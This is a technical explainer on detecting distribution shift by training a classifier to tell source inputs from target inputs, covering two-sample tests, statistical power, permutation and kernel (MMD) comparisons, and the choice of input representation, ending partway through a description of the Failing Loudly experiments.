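# Detecting Distribution Shift with a Classifier That Tells Training Inputs from Test Inputs

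## The problem, and the idea of classifying by origin

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later used on. Developers usually set aside part of their data, measure the model's error on it, and expect about the same error in use. That expectation holds only if later inputs resemble the earlier ones. The set-aside data can't reveal when they stop doing so, because it came from the same source as the training data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on other images from the engine but failed in a real car, because it had learned to recognize the one simple texture that the engine used for every roadside.

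Correct answers would expose such a failure quickly, but once a model is in use, they tend to arrive late or not at all. The inputs, however, are available immediately and at no cost. One way to check for a change using the inputs alone is to train a second classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones. If it succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ systematically.

The source distribution, P, produced the model's training inputs, which are called the source sample. The target distribution, Q, produces the inputs the model must now handle, and a collection of these, usually without labels, is the target sample. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) describe a typical case in which radiologists annotate scans, engineers train a system on them, and the hospital then installs a new MRI scanner whose images look different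 because of its calibration and vendor. Scans from the old machines are the source sample, and scans from the new one are the target sample. The system that reads the scans is the task model, whose reliability is in question. The domain classifier is a second classifier that sorts scans by machine.

### What can change

Write x for an input and y for its label. Three things can differ between source and target.

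In covariate shift, the distribution of x changes while the relation between x and y stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but a pedestrian still has the same label.

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. The standard example is an epidemic, in which more people have the disease but those who have it show the usual symptoms.

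The third possibility is that the relation between inputs and labels changes, so that the same input should now get a different label. Many writers call this concept shift or concept drift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of the name for a soft drink, which varies by region of the United States, so a translation system that uses the right word for one city can use the wrong word for another.

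Sources agree more on the kinds of shift than on what to call them. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, use "concept drift" only for a simultaneous change in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and outputs. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a dataset-assessment library, uses the term for a change in that relation while the inputs stay the same, and adds that real shifts often involve all three kinds at once.

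A domain classifier receives only x, so it can detect only changes that affect the distribution of x. Covariate shift does this by definition. Label shift usually does too, because a different mix of labels produces a different mix of inputs. Suppose that 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. If 10% of the population is ill, 17% has a fever; if 30% is ill, 31% does. A domain classifier could detect the extra fevers, but it could not tell whether they came from an epidemic or from a change in who visits the clinic. The cause matters to the task model because in the epidemic the chance that a feverish patient is ill rises from 47% to 77%, so the old relation between symptom and diagnosis no longer holds. Under pure covariate shift, that relation would still be correct.

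If the relation between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not, the inputs alone cannot reveal the change. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which every cat is now labeled "dog" and every dog "cat". The pictures are unchanged, so no method that looks only at pictures can detect the switch. For the same reason, predicting target labels from source labels requires an assumption about the kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate shift and label shift as arguably the most popular such assumptions, but also notes the criticism that neither alone is sufficient for common tasks. Detecting a difference between P and Q requires no such assumption, but interpreting the difference does.

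### A changed population and an unusual input

Whether a population has changed and whether a single input is unusual are different questions, though people often confuse them. DataEval uses drift detection on a batch to answer the first and out-of-distribution detection on a single sample to answer the second. According to DataEval, a deployed system needs both.

Suppose a clinic trained its model on patients of all ages. If every patient this month is over eighty, the population has changed, even though no single patient is unusual. Now suppose that three scans in a batch of ten thousand came from a broken machine. The batch as a whole may look just like the source sample, and a test on it will probably find no shift, but the model is most likely to fail on those three scans. A domain classifier gives one number for the whole sample (how well it separates the two groups) and one for each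 input (how strongly it assigns that input to the target). The first number helps show whether the population has changed. The second needs care when used to judge a single input, as the running example below shows.

### The construction

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set the procedure out for two samples of equal size:

1. Give every source input the label 0 and every target input the label 1. These labels record origin only; the task's own labels play no part.
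2. Pool the inputs, shuffle them, and split the pool into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a binary classifier on the training part to predict origin.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.

If P and Q are the same distribution, the accuracy should stay near one half. To see why, let A be the set of inputs to which the trained classifier assigns the label "target". It is right about a source input that falls outside A and about a target input that falls inside it. With equal numbers of each, its expected accuracy on new inputs is

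½ [1 − P(A)] + ½ Q(A) = ½ + ½ [Q(A) − P(A)].

When P = Q, the last bracket is zero for every A. A deep network and a coin toss then do equally well, because an input contains no information about its origin.

The argument requires that the held-out inputs had no influence on A. A flexible classifier can score perfectly on its own training inputs even when P = Q, because one that copies the label of the nearest stored example finds each training input stored with its correct label. Only the held-out accuracy is evidence about whether P and Q differ. It also varies by chance, so 53% on a few hundred inputs may mean nothing, and deciding whether the accuracy is far enough above one half requires a statistical test.

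Unequal sample sizes also make accuracy misleading. With 9,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, a classifier that always answers "source" is right 90% of the time without having learned any difference between them. The samples can be balanced, or accuracy can be replaced by a measure that doesn't depend on their proportions, such as the AUC (area under the ROC curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen target input receives a higher score from the classifier than a randomly chosen source input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

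### The best possible domain classifier

If someone knew the source density p(x) and the target density q(x) exactly, how well could they sort inputs by origin?

With balanced samples, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input x came from the target:

P(target | x) = q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

The best rule is to answer "target" wherever this exceeds one half, which is wherever q(x) > p(x). That choice of A collects every input that adds to Q(A) − P(A) and leaves out every input that subtracts from it, so it makes the difference as large as any set can. This largest difference has a name, the total variation distance or TV, and it also equals half the area between the two density curves, ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Putting it into the formula for accuracy gives

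best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ TV.

A trained classifier finds some set A, but rarely the best one, so twice its true accuracy minus one is a lower bound on the total variation distance. We can estimate this bound from held-out accuracy. High held-out accuracy is good evidence that the distributions differ, while accuracy near one half may mean that they are the same or that this type of classifier cannot represent the difference.

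This shortfall can be useful. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, argue that total variation is too sensitive for practical use. Two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is 5 can be a noticeable distance apart (0.2 in their example, or 0.1 here, because their definition has an extra factor of 2), even though the difference doesn't matter in practice. They also note that over an infinite domain such as the real line, no fixed sample size is enough to detect every pair of distributions that are far apart in total variation. They therefore look for differences only on a chosen family of sets, such as intervals or rectangles. Choosing a type of domain classifier restricts the search in a similar way, since a linear model can find only differences that a flat boundary exposes.

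The classifier's output holds more than a yes or no. Dividing the probability of "target" by the probability of "source" cancels the common denominator and leaves q(x)/p(x), the density ratio, which measures how much more likely an input is under the target distribution than under the source distribution. For unequal samples the formula needs one correction, which Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, derive from Bayes' rule:

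q(x)/p(x) = (number of source inputs / number of target inputs) × P(target | x) / P(source | x).

Estimating p and q separately would require modelling two full distributions over inputs such as photographs. The formula requires only a model of one binary variable, but the classifier's probabilities must be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than classifying most inputs correctly. Where the source density is zero, the ratio has no finite value, so reweighting cannot make up for inputs the source never produces.

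### A running example

Suppose the source distribution is N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is N(1,1), the same bell curve moved one unit to the right. This shift could occur if a sensor began to read one unit too high.

The two curves cross halfway between the means, so the best rule labels every x above 0.5 "target". Of the target inputs, 69.1% lie above that threshold, compared with 30.9% of the source inputs. The difference, 0.383 when computed from unrounded values, is the total variation distance, and the best accuracy is ½ + 0.383/2 = 0.691. No classifier can do better in the long run, so a domain classifier that reaches 69% here uses essentially all the information x gives about origin, even though it misclassifies nearly a third of the inputs.

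The AUC of the same rule is 0.760, which is the probability that a target input is larger than a source input, since their difference is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 2. Accuracy and AUC are on different scales, so a reader comparing two reports of drift should check which one each report uses. With nine source inputs for every target input, the AUC is still 0.760, but accuracy barely reveals the shift, because the best attainable accuracy is 90.1% and always answering "source" achieves 90%.

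For these two curves the density ratio has the simple form exp(x − 0.5):

| x | Density ratio q(x)/p(x) | P(target given x), balanced samples |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 0.82 |

An input at x = 2 is 4.48 times as likely under the target as under the source. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the best classifier gives it a 0.82 probability of being a target input. With nine source inputs for every target input, that probability drops to 0.33. Multiplying the corresponding odds, about 0.5, by nine recovers the ratio of 4.48.

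The score of a single input is easy to misread because it compares two distributions and does not measure how rare the input is under either one. In the row for x = −4, the domain classifier assigns the input to the source with 99% confidence, even though the source produces a value that low only about three times in 100,000. The confidence is high because the target produces such values even more rarely.

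The size of the shift also doesn't determine how much it harms the task model. Bayram and Ahmed simulated covariate shift, in one case by moving a two-dimensional normal distribution three units along one axis. At that distance, the best possible domain classifier would be right 93% of the time. Yet across their two-dimensional experiments, the performance of the most robust task model, a random forest, fell by only 0.1% to 2.08%. In the four-dimensional experiments, where the complexity of the function to be learned mattered most, performance fell by more than 25% in most cases.

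### Where the idea came from

Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, presented the method to particle physicists in September 2003. Classical tests for comparing two samples work well for a single measured quantity and poorly for many at once. *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing* proposes pooling the samples, training any classifier to separate them, which reduces the many measurements to one score, and applying a classical one-dimensional test to the scores. Friedman did not use the classifier's accuracy as the test statistic. A year later, Kifer and colleagues, working on databases, wanted to detect when the distribution of records in a stream changes. They compared a fixed reference window with a sliding window of recent data, using a distance defined over a chosen family of sets. That distance is the forerunner of the H-divergence, which is used in the theory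 of a model's error under shift. In 2007 Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, in *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions*, aimed to correct the task model. They trained it on source examples weighted by the density ratio, so that inputs common in the target sample counted for more, without modelling either distribution explicitly. Their later journal article notes that Prentice and Pyke had used a similar formula in 1979 for medical studies that compare patients with healthy controls.

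Lopez-Paz and Oquab gave the version that reports plain held-out accuracy much of its present form. They credit Friedman with the reduction to classification and note that neuroscientists were by then using it increasingly often. In a doctoral thesis, Gerber (2025) proved that tests based on classifier accuracy, which are popular, are also near-optimal.

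## Testing whether the two samples differ

A held-out accuracy of 54% could mean that the source and target distributions differ, or it could be luck. Lopez-Paz and Oquab decide between the two with a five-step classifier two-sample test. The first four steps, already described, produce the domain classifier's accuracy on the held-out part. The fifth computes a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if P and Q were the same distribution. The test raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a significance level α, often 5% or 1%, that the user chose in advance. This level is the rate of false alarms the user accepts when nothing has changed.

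### From accuracy to a p-value

If P = Q, each held-out prediction is right with probability one half, like a coin toss. The number of correct predictions among n held-out inputs then follows a Binomial(n, ½) distribution. For large n the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n), so its distance from chance in standard deviations is

z = 2√n × (accuracy − ½).

With 1,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy of 0.54 gives z = 2.53 and p ≈ 0.006, which is significant at both the 5% and 1% levels. The same accuracy on 200 inputs gives z = 1.13 and p ≈ 0.13, which is not significant at either level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked the false-alarm rate by drawing both samples from one normal distribution, at sizes from 25 to 10,000. The rate stayed within the chosen 5%, allowing for random variation over 100 repetitions.

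The coin-toss model assumes independent inputs, which real data often are not. Suppose the source sample consists of frames from ten videos and the target sample of frames from ten other videos of the same kind. A random split puts frames from every video in both the classifier's training set and its held-out set, so the classifier can score well just by recognizing the videos. Keeping all frames from a video in the same set prevents this. The binomial p-value will still be too small, because a thousand frames from a few videos contain less evidence than a thousand unrelated images.

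Developers can also create false alarms by trying several classifiers and reporting the best held-out accuracy. To avoid this, they can compare any number of classifiers on the training part alone, optionally with cross-validation, and then test only the chosen one on the held-out part, once.

### How small a shift the test can detect

The significance level limits false alarms but says nothing about missed shifts. For those the relevant quantity is power, the probability of an alarm when P and Q do differ. Let ε be the classifier's expected accuracy minus one half. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximation

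power ≈ Φ( [ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2] / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula compares two things. At α = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the test raises an alarm when the accuracy exceeds ½ + 1.645/(2√n). Under a real shift, the accuracy varies around ½ + ε with variance (¼ − ε²)/n. The power is the probability that it lands above the alarm threshold.

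If ε = 0.05, the classifier's expected accuracy is 55%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the threshold is 52.6% and the power is about 0.94. With 200 inputs, the threshold rises to 55.8%, above the expected accuracy, and the power drops to 0.41. Failing to detect a shift with the smaller test would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

The sensor in the running example reads one unit too high. Smaller errors show how quickly the demand for data grows:

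| Sensor error | Best possible accuracy | Held-out inputs for 80% power at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 69.1% | about 40 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | about 160 |
| 0.25 | 55.0% | about 620 |
| 0.1 | 52.0% | about 3,900 |

Halving the classifier's margin over chance roughly quadruples the number of inputs required. These figures exclude the data used to train the classifier and assume it has already found the best boundary.

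### How much data to train on

The test's power depends on the product of ε and √n. Training on more of the inputs tends to raise ε but leaves fewer held out for the test, which lowers √n. A flexible classifier can find complicated differences but needs more training data, while a simple one leaves more data for the test but may miss the difference altogether.

Two theoretical results differ on how to split the data between training and testing. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, studied linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that estimates the mean of each class and draws a flat boundary between them. They found that an even split maximizes the test's power for equal-sized samples from two normal distributions with known covariance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*,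 derived a bound for a related test that learns a measure of similarity. Under this bound, the number of training points should grow only a little faster than N^(3/4), where N is the total, so the training share shrinks as N grows. The results differ because Kim and colleagues let the number of measurements per input grow with the sample, so the learning problem never becomes easy. Liu and colleagues keep the two distributions fixed, so additional training data eventually improves little.

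Cross-fitting uses every input for both training and scoring. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. The five classifiers share most of their training data, so the scores are dependent and the binomial formula no longer applies. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proves, under stated conditions, that both a split-sample and a cross-fit statistic are approximately normal in large samples, and gives variance estimates for each. The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on how good the classifier is, though a better one gives more power. The test also includes a tolerance δ and raises an alarm only when the statistic is significantly above ½ + δ, so a user with a very large sample can ignore differences too small to matter.

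### Permutation tests

If P = Q, the labels of origin are arbitrary, and shuffling them produces data just as probable as the original. A permutation test therefore shuffles the labels repeatedly to simulate the accuracy expected by chance. Kim and colleagues describe two versions. In half-permutation, the analyst keeps the trained classifier, shuffles the origin labels of the held-out inputs many times, and recomputes the accuracy each time. In full permutation, the analyst shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier after each shuffle. Both versions reject P = Q if the real accuracy is higher than a fraction 1 − α of all the accuracies, real and shuffled combined.

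Both versions keep the false-alarm rate at or below α for any sample size, whereas the normal approximation guarantees this only in the limit. Half-permutation takes much less computation, but full permutation may have more power because the shuffled accuracies can take more distinct values, which allows a finer threshold. Neither needs a huge number of shuffles. Kim and colleagues prove that 20 are enough at α = 0.05 for the power to approach one as the sample grows, and they used 200 in their simulations. More shuffles give a finer p-value, since the smallest possible p-value with m shuffles is 1/(m + 1).

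With full permutation, which retrains the classifier after each shuffle of the labels, the analyst can measure accuracy on the same inputs the classifier was trained on. That accuracy is inflated, but the classifiers trained on shuffled labels overfit too, so the comparison remains fair. In simulations with 200 measurements per input and 200 inputs per sample, Kim and colleagues found slightly more power with held-out data. In their further simulations, training accuracy tended to give more power when there were few measurements or few inputs. Shuffling individual inputs doesn't account for dependence between them, so with video frames the analyst has to shuffle whole videos.

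### Samples of unequal size

Because plain accuracy misleads when one sample is much larger than the other, Kim and colleagues average the error rates of the two classes instead. Let E₀ be the share of source inputs that the classifier gets wrong and E₁ the share of target inputs. The balanced error (E₀ + E₁)/2 is one half for any classifier that ignores its input, whatever the proportions. With n₀ source and n₁ target inputs in the held-out part, the test statistic is

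z = (1 − E₀ − E₁) / √( E₀(1 − E₀)/n₀ + E₁(1 − E₁)/n₁ ).

The denominator depends mostly on the size of the smaller sample. If the two error rates are similar, a test with 900 source and 100 target inputs is about as sensitive as one with 360 inputs split evenly between the two samples. Even unlimited source inputs would raise that figure only to 400, so collecting more target inputs is the better way to make the test more sensitive.

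Training on unbalanced data can lower a classifier's balanced accuracy, so balancing the error afterward isn't enough. In the running example with nine source inputs for every target input, the classifier with the highest plain accuracy predicts "target" only when x exceeds 2.70. Its balanced accuracy is 52.1%, compared with 69.1% for a cutoff at x = 0.5. The developer can avoid this loss by giving the classes equal weight in training, or by predicting "target" whenever the estimated probability of "target" exceeds 0.1, the target's share of the data.

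### Accuracy, AUC or the scores themselves

Accuracy counts an input just beyond the decision boundary the same as one far beyond it. The AUC uses the order of the classifier's scores, and a test can also compare the average score in each sample. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) compares the average logit, the logarithm of the odds that an input came from the target.

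The choice of test statistic affects how much held-out data is needed. In the running example, suppose the sensor reads 0.25 units too high, the held-out part contains 500 inputs from each distribution, and the classifier is the best possible. The expected accuracy is 55.0%, which is 3.15 standard deviations above chance. The expected AUC is 0.570, which is 3.84 standard deviations above chance by the standard Mann–Whitney formula for ranks. For a comparison of mean logits, the figure is 3.95 standard deviations. A test based on accuracy would need nearly 60% more held-out data to match the mean-logit test, while one based on AUC would need about 6% more.

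This case favours the mean because normal distributions rarely produce extreme values. A few confidently wrong logits can dominate an average, while the AUC uses only each input's rank. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that their argument extends from accuracy to real-valued losses, in which case the formula for power includes the variance of the loss.

### Comparison with kernel tests

Kernel tests compare the two samples without training a classifier. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares similarity within each distribution with similarity across them:

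MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. For N(0,1) and N(1,1) with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, two inputs from the same distribution have an average similarity of 0.577 and two from different distributions 0.489, so MMD² is 0.177. With a Gaussian kernel the MMD is zero only if P = Q. The name comes from an equivalent definition: the MMD is the largest difference in mean value between P and Q that any function in a certain family can show, where the kernel determines the family. The analyst estimates it from the samples and usually finds the alarm threshold by permutation.

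Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared their test with several kernel tests on 5,903 papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS), published between 1988 and 2015. Each task was to detect that papers on one subject differ from papers on another. The classifier was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. The significance level was 1%, and each rate is an average over 500 trials:

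| Subjects compared | Held-out size | Classifier test | MMD, all pairs | MMD, fast version | Mean-embedding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference with itself (false alarms) | 215 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Bayesian inference, deep learning | 216 | 1.00 | 0.906 | 0.262 | 0.954 |
| Bayesian inference, learning theory | 138 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.238 | 0.990 |
| Bayesian inference, neuroscience | 394 | 1.00 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 1.00 |
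| Learning theory, deep learning | 149 | 1.00 | 0.876 | 0.500 | 0.956 |
| Learning theory, neuroscience | 146 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.538 | 0.960 |

The fast version of the MMD uses far fewer pairs of inputs than the full version. The mean-embedding test compares the two samples by their average similarity to a few reference points, chosen to make the difference between the samples as easy to detect as possible.

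The classifier test detected every difference in every trial and had the lowest false-alarm rate, while the all-pairs MMD exceeded its 1% false-alarm limit. These problems were easy, though, because papers on neuroscience and on learning theory use very different words. The best kernel tests also came close to full power. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the all-pairs MMD reached a power of 1.00 and the classifier test 0.997.

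One of their synthetic experiments shows more clearly what a learned test adds. They compared a normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, after giving both the same mean and variance. The classical Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test did worst because it detects differences in average rank, and here there were none. The Kuiper test, which is designed for one-dimensional data, did best. The neural-network classifier and the mean-embedding test did almost as well, although neither is specific to one dimension.

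### What the theory guarantees

The most general guarantee is consistency, which means that the test's power approaches one as the samples grow. Kim and colleagues prove this whenever the classifier's true accuracy converges to a value above one half. Their result holds for any type of classifier and any number of measurements per input, with either a permutation test or the normal approximation. It does not give a sample size at which the power becomes adequate, and it does not apply if the classifier cannot represent the difference.

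For a sharper answer they turned to a case where theory also supplies the best possible test. Two normal distributions share a covariance matrix and differ slightly in their means. The number of measurements d grows in proportion to the total number of inputs n, while the difference shrinks, so that even the best classifier's accuracy approaches 50%. Write Δ² for the squared distance between the means, scaled by the covariance. With equal samples, an even split and a known covariance, the power of the accuracy test based on linear discriminant analysis approaches

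Φ( −z_α + nΔ²/√(32πd) ),

where z_α is 1.645 at the 5% level. For the best possible test, a version of Hotelling's classical test for a difference in means, the formula is the same without the π. The relative efficiency of the accuracy test is therefore 1/√π ≈ 0.564, which means that it needs about 1.77 times as many inputs for the same power. With a sample on which the best test has 80% power, the accuracy test has about 40%.

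In their more general formula, the efficiency for samples of equal size is √(2κ(1 − κ)) × √(2/π), where κ is the share of data used for training. At κ = ½, the first factor is 0.707, the loss from splitting the data, and the second is 0.798, the loss from reducing each score to a yes or no. By the same approximations, a test that averaged the linear scores over the held-out half would avoid the second loss and have about 54% power where the best test has 80%. Training on 80% of the data would lower the accuracy test's efficiency to 0.45. Reducing the scores to yes or no requires only 25% more data here, rather than nearly 60% more as in the sensor example, because additional data now also improves the classifier.

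A classifier too inaccurate to be useful on single inputs can still reveal a shift, because a tiny advantage over chance becomes detectable across many predictions. The 2016 version of *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman) cites Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one. Learning a good classifier looks like the harder problem. For a fixed difference in means, it typically requires the sample size n to grow in proportion to the dimension d, while the test only needs n to grow faster than √d.

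Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, prove a result that seems to contradict the efficiency of 0.564. For two-sample testing, in every class of distributions they study, classifier tests need the fewest inputs possible up to a constant factor. This minimum, called the minimax sample complexity, is the number of inputs the best test needs in the worst case, when P and Q can be any pair in a broad class that lie at least a given total variation distance apart. One of the classes contains distributions over k categories in which no category is much more common than average. If the distance is at least t and the allowed error probability is fixed, the minimax sample complexity is of order √k/t². A simple classifier test achieves this when k isn't too large. It collects the categories that appeared more often in one sample's training half and checks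 whether they also appear more often in that sample's held-out half. Gerber and colleagues prove similar results for smooth densities and for a standard model of signals in Gaussian noise. In some of the other testing problems they consider, the classifier tests match the optimum only up to logarithmic factors.

The two results are compatible because minimax optimality here is defined only up to constant factors. A test that always needs 1.77 times the optimal number of inputs is still minimax optimal, because the ratio doesn't grow as the problem becomes harder. Kim and colleagues calculate the constant in one special case, while Gerber and colleagues show that the ratio is bounded in much broader classes. The constant would matter to someone planning a study with 300 patients. The broader result also concerns classifiers built for the proof, so it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary neural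 network will do as well.

### Whether thresholding wastes power

Liu and colleagues object that an accuracy test discards the classifier's confidence, which greatly increases the variance of the statistic. They also show that the accuracy test is an MMD test with a very crude kernel. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to the target, and let the kernel be ¼ if both inputs lie in A and 0 otherwise. Then MMD² is ¼[P(A) − Q(A)]², so the MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and one half. Replacing this kernel with the product of the two inputs' scores gives the test on mean logits. Because both tests use kernels, a richer kernel might do better.

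Their alternative is a deep kernel. A neural network turns each input into a list of features, and a Gaussian kernel on those features, combined with one on the raw inputs, measures similarity. They train the network to maximize the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximizes power in large samples. They then run a permutation test on held-out data. Unlike a domain classifier, whose whole decision function is fixed during training, a deep kernel fixes only the measure of similarity. Computing the MMD on the held-out data then amounts to choosing, from the functions the kernel allows, the one whose average differs most between the two samples.

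The deep kernel had the highest average power in all of their benchmark comparisons on real data, including one on a subtle shift between two sets of photographs. With 200 handwritten digits and 200 images from a generative model, the accuracy test had a power of 0.19, the logit test 0.23 and the deep kernel 0.56. With 400 of each, the figures were 0.65, 0.71 and 1.00. The gaps were smaller on particle-physics data, where the four chosen measurements carry little information about the difference. At a sample size of 5,000, the accuracy test outperformed the logit test, 0.59 to 0.45, while the deep kernel reached 0.70.

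How much of the advantage comes from avoiding the threshold? Liu and colleagues varied the kernel and the training objective separately and averaged the power over four datasets:

| Statistic | Trained to classify | Trained for power |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.553 | not tested |
| Mean logit | 0.658 | 0.704 |
| Deep kernel | 0.597 | 0.761 |

Keeping the scores instead of thresholding them raised the average from 0.553 to 0.658. The deep kernel beat the mean logit only when the network was trained to maximize test power, and did worse with ordinary classification training. These results give some support to the objection to thresholding, but the training objective mattered at least as much.

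Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy also suspected that a yes-or-no output would lose too much information, but their theorems show that in the worst case it raises the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. To achieve this, the classifier sometimes has to be very unbalanced, assigning only a small set of inputs to one class. Let s be the difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to that set, and let τ bound the variance of a single yes-or-no answer. The number of held-out inputs that suffices is proportional to (1/s)(1 + τ/s). For s = 0.02, this expression equals 675 when τ is 0.25, the value for a balanced classifier, but only 100 when τ is 0.02. A small set that almost never contains source inputs can therefore give better evidence than a large set with the same difference in probability.

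A test based on such a classifier also needs the right null distribution. Suppose 2% of target inputs show a camera artefact that no source input has, and the classifier flags exactly those. Among 500 source and 500 target inputs, it flags about ten, all from the target, so its accuracy is 51%. Binomial(1,000, ½) gives a p-value of 0.27. Half-permutation gives about 0.001, because randomly shuffling the labels would put all ten flagged inputs in the target sample only about once in a thousand shuffles. The p-values differ because the binomial formula greatly overstates how much accuracy can vary by chance when the sample sizes are fixed and the classifier nearly always answers "source".

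In *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023) found experimentally that thresholding can even increase power. The task was to decide whether an unlabelled sample contained a signal, given simulated examples with and without it. They chose the threshold that maximized the estimated significance of the difference, not necessarily a probability of one half. This improved detection in simulated Higgs boson data, where 100 signal events were mixed with 1,000 background events, but it did not help detect computer-generated images hidden among real photographs.

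Heavy tails are another reason to threshold. Kim and colleagues extended their power formula to t-distributions and found that the accuracy test becomes relatively more efficient as extreme values become more common. An outlier can change the count of correct answers by at most one, no matter how far it shifts the sample mean.

Kim and colleagues recommend a flexible classifier for abundant or highly structured data, such as photographs of two beetle species, where the difference is hard to specify in advance. For scarce or relatively unstructured data, where the analyst can say in advance what kind of difference matters, they recommend a test designed for that difference, such as Hotelling's test for a change in means.

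## Choosing the input representation and the detector

A domain classifier for photographs can use the pixels, features that a pretrained network computes from them, or the task model's outputs. Other two-sample tests can use the same representations and don't require training a domain classifier. The combination of representation and test that detects the most shifts depends on the kind of data, the kind of shift and the number of target inputs.

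### What each representation can miss

The test receives a representation φ(x) in place of the input x. Every set of values of φ corresponds to a set of inputs, so any difference in probability between P and Q after applying φ was already present in the inputs. Applying φ can therefore reduce the total variation distance between P and Q but never increase it. A representation helps only by making the remaining difference easier to detect with limited data.

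Raw inputs keep every difference between the training and test samples, including unimportant ones such as a new image-compression setting. The classifier also has to find the differences among thousands of pixels, with only those two samples to learn from.

A pretrained network turns an image into a few hundred numbers, called features, just before its last layer. Because the network has learned to respond to shapes and textures, a simple classifier on its features may need few examples to detect a change in content. But the classifier will miss changes that the network learned to ignore. For example, a network trained to identify animals in any lighting may compute nearly the same features for day and night images.

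The task model's outputs compress the input further, often to one number per class. Suppose the task model in the running example gives a warning when the sensor reads above 3. When the sensor reads one unit too high, warnings rise from 0.1% of readings to 2.3%, so the total variation distance between training and test warnings is only 0.021, compared with 0.383 for the readings. If the model instead gives a probability of danger that rises steadily with the reading, each reading has its own probability and the distance stays at 0.383. Probabilities are therefore usually a better representation than predicted labels.

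Neither reveals a change that the task model doesn't respond to. If a new kind of obstacle appears on the roads and the model labels it "empty road" with its usual confidence, the outputs may look normal even though the model is failing.

The source sample for the test should consist of inputs the network did not train on. Task models tend to be more confident on their own training inputs, so comparing outputs on those inputs with outputs on the target sample can raise an alarm even when P = Q.

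### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed testing the task model's outputs in 2018, under the name black-box shift detection. The method needs no access to the model's inner workings, and its justification assumes label shift. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entries give the probability of each predicted label for each true label. Under label shift C stays the same, so

predicted label frequencies = C × true label frequencies.

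If C is invertible, any change in the true frequencies changes the predicted ones. Suppose a model is right about 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people. When the share of people who are ill rises by 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, the share the model labels "ill" rises by 16 points, from 18% to 34%. If the model is right only 60% of the time in each group, the share labeled "ill" rises by only 4 points, from 42% to 46%, and detecting the change takes far more data.

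The change shrinks here by factors of 0.8 and 0.2, which are eigenvalues of the two confusion matrices. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) prove a version for any number of classes, showing that as a model's predictions become more random, some label shifts barely change them. They also randomly corrupted the predictions of real models and found that the test's power fell as the corruption increased.

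For other kinds of shift there is no such guarantee. Whether the method works on them is an empirical matter.

### The design of Failing Loudly

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared output-based tests with a domain classifier and several other detectors on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. They trained their networks on 50,000 MNIST images or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, kept 10,000 others as the source sample, and altered another 10,000 to make the target sample. They gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 target images.

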